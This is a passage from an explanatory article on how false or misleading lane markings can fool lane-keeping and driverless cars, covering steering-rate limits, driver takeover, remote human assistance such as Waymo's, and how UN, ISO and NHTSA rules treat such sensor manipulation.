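One way to give drivers more time is to limit how sharply the system can steer. UN Regulation No. 79, which applies in Europe and many other countries but not in the United States, does this for lane-keeping systems. It limits their sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² and the average rate at which that acceleration changes to 5 m/s³. Under these limits, the acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to build up, during which the car drifts:

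5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 m

It covers the rest of the 0.735 m to the edge of a highway lane in about another 0.4 seconds. The total is nearly one second, compared with 0.79 seconds for the fastest swerve calculated earlier at 65 mph. The rule makes the swerve gentler but gives the driver only a fifth of a second more.

To keep the car in its lane for the full 2.5 seconds, the limit would have to be much lower:

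2 × 0.735 / 2.5² ≈ 0.24 m/s²

Following a bend with a radius of 500 m at 65 mph takes 1.7 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so a system limited to less than that could not follow an ordinary curve. The software would instead have to allow sharp steering only where a source other than the road markings, such as a map, showed a bend.

Drivers are a better defence against slow mistakes. In the Minnesota tests, they took over when a car headed for the barriers, and the man who died in Mountain View had corrected two similar errors on earlier drives. But the Minnesota drivers were researchers watching for errors, and many drivers in the simulator study of Autopilot failed to prevent a crash even with several seconds to act. Software like that of Jiao and colleagues could help drivers, because a car that drifts 0.3 m and stays in its lane gives them time to notice. No study described here has tested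 such software together with real drivers.

### Solid lines and remote help

A driverless car has no driver to steer it over a line of salt. Whether the car may cross the line on its own depends partly on the law. In the United States, a solid line can discourage crossing or prohibit it, depending on where it is, so a car that never crossed one would be stricter than the rules require.

Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre, and send a human supervisor enough information to judge it. The supervisor may then approve the manoeuvre. With this procedure, a salt circle would delay a car rather than trap it, because a person looking at the camera pictures would probably recognise the salt at once.

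Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described a similar arrangement in 2024. When one of its cars meets an unclear situation, such as a lane closed for roadworks, it can send a question to a remote worker, who can view live pictures and suggest a path. The worker doesn't steer the car. Waymo says its software takes the answer into account but remains in control of the driving.

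Remote help works only if enough people are available. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some sent a remote worker a confirmation request first. The company later said that a spike in these requests had created a backlog, and that the delays had added to the congestion. Many false lines laid on the same day might cause a similar backlog, though a single salt ring would not.

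Remote help is also useless when the car does not detect a problem. It can help a car that stops at a line it will not cross, because the car then requests assistance. A car that follows a false bend in the lane markings sends no request, and at 65 mph it would leave the lane before anyone could respond.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers in Europe and many other countries to assess and manage cybersecurity risks. It defines cybersecurity as protection of electrical or electronic components from cyber threats. A painted line does not attack a component, because the camera still works as intended. However, the regulation's list of threats includes manipulating what a sensor measures, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A regulator could reasonably argue that misleading marks belong in the same assessment, although the regulation does not state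 this.

The international standard ISO 21448 suits ordinary stray marks better than deliberate sabotage, which is mainly a matter for cybersecurity. The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a sensor or algorithm can't handle the conditions, such as old lines at roadworks or dried brine. A row of stickers and a row of leftover paint flecks may therefore fall under different rules, even if they mislead the software in the same way.

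In the United States, NHTSA's non-binding cybersecurity guidance of 2022 comes closest to mentioning the problem. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to consider attempts to manipulate sensors, such as altered road signs and blinded cameras. None of these three documents prescribes a test in which a car has to cope with a false lane line.
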